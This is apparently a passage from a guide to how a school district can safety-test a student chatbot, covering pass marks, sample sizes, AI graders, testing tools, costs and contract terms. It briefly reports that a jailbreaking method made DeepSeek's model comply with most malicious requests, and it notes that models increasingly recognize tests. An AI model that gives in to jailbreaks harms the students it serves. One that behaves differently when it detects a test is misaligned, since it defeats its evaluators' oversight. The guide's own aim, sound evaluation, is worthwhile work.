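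Different behaviors need different pass marks. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. At that mark, a chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority therefore recommends adding "hard gates", which allow no failures in a test, for the most serious harms, including self-harm. In Litmus, a single failure on a high-stakes prompt leads to an investigation, whatever the overall score.

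A pass mark of zero failures gets stricter as the test gets longer. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations would pass a 299-conversation test 74% of the time, but a 3,000-conversation test only 5% of the time. A supplier that must report zero failures therefore has a reason to run a short test, so the district should set the number of conversations as well as the pass mark.

The district could also reduce false alarms by running a longer test and allowing one failure. With 473 conversations and one failure allowed, a chatbot with a 1% failure rate would still fail the test 95% of the time, but one with a 0.1% rate would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%. This rule is reasonable when the failure is a wrong answer about photosynthesis, but few schools would want to justify to parents a test that allowed one set of instructions for self-harm. After a failure that serious, it is better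 to investigate, get it fixed and test again with new scenarios.

If the district is choosing between products, it should run the same test on all of them. Fourtitude's testers found the share of successful attacks hard to interpret without a baseline. Twelve failures in 300 conversations are easier for a buyer to interpret if a competing product failed twice on the same test.

### Who grades the replies

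A teacher can grade a few hundred replies but not tens of thousands, so most large tests use an AI model as the grader. The evidence on how well AI graders agree with people is fairly encouraging. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and human experts which of two chatbot replies was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81%.

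Judging which reply is more helpful is easier than judging whether a reply to a distressed child is safe. *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is closer to what a school needs because its graders apply doctors' written criteria. As a grader, GPT-4.1 matched the doctors' collective judgments better than the average doctor did in five of seven subject areas. Both graders are now old, and current models may well do better. But IMDA warns that AI graders can be inconsistent, can prefer longer replies and may not be good enough on subjective topics, where people also disagree.

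Overall agreement can also be misleading when failures are rare. If 1% of replies are harmful, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect human grader 99% of the time. The district needs to know what share of the harmful replies the grader catches.

A study can easily omit a check for wrong answers that its grader marked right. Kelly and colleagues used one AI model to grade the answers and another to review those marked wrong. The second model flagged only about 3% of these as possibly right, which is good evidence that the grader seldom failed a correct answer. It doesn't show how often the grader passed a wrong one, and the review was also done by AI.

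#### Correcting for what graders miss

If graders catch 70% of failures, a chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations will appear to fail in 0.7%. A buyer then needs 427 conversations instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

To find out what its grader misses, the district can give it transcripts that a clinician has already judged harmful. If the grader catches 35 out of 50, the best estimate of its catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 56% to 81%. At 56%, the district would need 534 conversations.

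AI graders also raise false alarms. Suppose a grader catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe replies. In 1,000 conversations with a chatbot that fails 1% of the time, the grader would flag seven real failures and about 20 safe replies. Counting every flag as a failure would make the chatbot's failure rate look almost three times as high as it is. But a person can read 27 transcripts in an hour or two, so an AI grader is useful for picking out transcripts for a person to check.

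Human graders need checking too. Two people should independently grade at least a sample of the same transcripts, without knowing which product or student group each came from. If they often disagree, the district should rewrite the criterion before grading the remaining transcripts.

### What the test would cost one district

These are rough, invented estimates for a first test.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
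|---|---|---|
| Write criteria and scenarios | 100 scenarios | 20 |
| Run and grade short conversations | 300 | 15 |
| Run and grade hour-long conversations | 10 | 10 |
| Compare feedback on paired essays | 580 outputs | 10 |
| Check the grading and investigate failures | | 10 |
| Total | | 65 |

The total is similar to the time spent on pilot tests in Singapore, many of which took the organization and the testing firm a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. A few took hundreds of hours. Most used a few hundred test cases, partly because participants spent so much time deciding what to test.

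The weakest part of this plan is the small number of long conversations. Even if the chatbot passes all ten, it could still fail in a quarter of such conversations. Software that simulates the student can run many more.

### Tests already in use

#### Singapore

The AI Verify Foundation followed the pilot with a permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on July 7, 2025, according to the OECD. The foundation introduces companies to testing firms and gives guidance. The testing firm runs the tests and may charge for them, though the foundation has been working toward paying part of the fee. By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, including a chatbot that helps children and teenagers with their emotions, according to the foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

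This is a promising model for getting products tested, but it doesn't help other buyers much. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay confidential between the company and its tester, and participants publish only limited details of how they tested. A school can use those details to learn how to test a children's chatbot, but it can't find out whether that chatbot passed. In May 2026 Singapore also announced a program to accredit AI testers, which should at least help buyers choose a tester.

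Litmus is closer to what a group of school districts would need. UNDP's *Responsible AI* describes it as a "testing-as-a-service platform" that public agencies can use before they launch an application. GovTech Singapore, the government technology agency that built it, says Litmus can also run regular automated checks and adapt its scenarios to different uses. One expert team maintains the prompts, so each agency doesn't need its own team.

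#### Open tools

Several free tools can run a test automatically. IMDA's tests are gradually becoming available in Moonshot, an open-source program that uses menus instead of code. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes the steps: a user enters an access key for the application, chooses a test and an AI grader, sets the number of prompts and gets a rating from A to E. A school technician could probably manage this. But a user who runs only a few prompts could get an A that means very little, so the rating should appear with the number of prompts.

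Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, is more flexible but requires some Python programming. The user supplies the scenarios, a way to reach the product and a rule for grading. Inspect then runs the scenarios as many times as the user likes, grades the responses and saves the transcripts.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, also writes the conversations. A user describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a student gradually revealing that they have stopped eating. One AI model plays the student over many turns, and another grades the transcript. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 such descriptions. Petri could turn the district's ten long conversations into several hundred, though somebody would need to check that the simulated students sound like real ones.

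These tools need a way to send messages automatically, and many classroom products have only a web page. In that case the supplier has to provide access, or a programmer has to automate the page. Five of the 17 Singapore tests had trouble with access or speed.

#### The US government

In August 2025, the General Services Administration opened USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try several companies' models before buying. Officials can use it to compare models on their own tasks without arranging a trial with each supplier.

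The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, runs more technical tests. In September 2025 it reported that when testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. DeepSeek has since released newer models. The result was useful to an agency deciding which models to rule out, but the center tested models, not finished products, so an agency would still have to test its own chatbot.

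#### Hospitals and the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Epic, which makes medical records software, sold a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, even though Epic kept the model's details confidential and few independent tests existed.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The researchers compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays with records of which patients later developed sepsis. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, so doctors would have had many false alarms to deal with.

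Epic's model scored 0.63 on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. That may be fair, but it supports local testing, since a hospital can't know how much tuning a product needs until it measures the results. Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

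Local testing is common in hospitals but not universal. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

A school district can copy one part of the Michigan method by running rewritten student questions through a chatbot before any student uses it, just as the hospital could judge the sepsis scores without letting them affect anyone's treatment. But the district has to write criteria and train graders because it has no record of what the chatbot should have said, whereas the hospital could check its scores against medical records that showed who had sepsis.

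#### Skills and money

| Approach | Skills | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A district's own test | Teachers, a counselor and someone who can do the calculations | About 65 hours in the example |
| A specialist tester, as in Singapore's pilot | Testers who know AI, and staff who know the use | Often 50 to 100 hours, or £4,000 to £8,000 at the earlier invented rate of £80 an hour |
| A shared service like Litmus | A central technical team, with local staff to adapt scenarios | Salaries and computing, shared among agencies |
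| Moonshot | A technician who can connect the product | Free software, plus charges for the models |
| Inspect or Petri | A programmer, and someone to check the grading | Free software, plus staff time and charges for the models |
| Federal testing | Government AI specialists | Public money |
| Hospital validation | Data scientists, clinicians and good records | Months of specialist work |

### Keeping the results valid

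A test result describes one version of a product under one set of conditions. After a joint testing exercise with other countries, the UK government's AISI reported that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The district should therefore record the date, model version, settings, exact prompts and grading criteria, and keep every transcript.

#### Test accounts and secret items

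The supplier should provide student accounts that work exactly like real ones. If an account has "test" in its name, the supplier or the model may treat it differently, and models increasingly recognize tests even without such cues. Before the first self-harm scenario, the district should warn whoever receives the product's safety alerts, or a counselor may try to find a student who doesn't exist. The staff who write and read these conversations may find them upsetting, so IMDA recommends supporting testers and limiting their exposure.

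Keeping test items secret prevents a supplier from fixing only the questions it has seen. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 puzzles and kept the other 432 private. Secrecy is harder for a district, because everything its testers type goes to the supplier's servers. The district should hold back some scenarios for the next round, replace some each time, and prohibit the supplier from using the test accounts' conversations to train or adjust the product. It can still give the supplier transcripts of failures, which the supplier needs to correct the product.

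#### Retesting after changes

IMDA recommends repeating tests after a significant change to the model, its instructions or the application, and running a smaller selection at regular intervals. A short retest can catch a serious decline. If a new version fails in 5% of conversations, 59 independent conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But a retest that short won't reliably detect that a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. The district would need about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

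The district can retest after a change only if it knows the change happened. A supplier that builds on another company's model should have to pass on any notice it receives of changes to that model. The district can also ask the same few questions every week and look for sudden differences in the answers.

#### Incident reports

Students and teachers will have far more conversations than any tester, so they need an easy way to report a bad reply with the transcript attached. The district should turn each confirmed report into a new scenario with several variations and add it to the next test. Reports can't replace testing. Many students won't recognize a bad reply or won't want an adult to read the conversation, so a small number of reports doesn't show that bad replies are rare.

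#### Contract terms

The contract should let the district:

- create test accounts with the same model, settings and filters that students get;
- test at any time, without notice, including with jailbreaks and invented students;
- receive notice of changes to the model or its instructions, with time to retest before students get the new version;
- publish the results and transcripts, and share them with other buyers;
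- switch off a feature, withhold payment or cancel if the product fails the agreed test.

Buyers can easily overlook the right to publish test results. Some software licenses forbid customers to publish them, and a district that accepts such a term can't warn neighboring districts. Suppliers will reasonably want to see the results first, since testers make mistakes. Two weeks should be enough for a supplier to point out an error, but a right to approve publication would let it hide a bad result.

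Small districts may need a state or consortium to negotiate these terms for them.

#### Pooling tests among buyers

If thirty districts each ran 100 conversations, they would have 3,000 in total, enough in principle to detect a failure rate of 0.1%. They would have to test the same version and use the same criteria, but they should write different scenarios. If the conversations within each district had a correlation of even 0.02, the 3,000 would be equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones, enough to detect a rate of about 0.3%.

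The districts would also need to grade alike. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in Singapore's pilot wanted standards under which two testers of the same system would get the same outcome. A consortium could check its districts' consistency by sending the same 50 transcripts to every district's graders. If one district fails 20 of them and another fails five, the consortium should resolve the difference before it combines their results.
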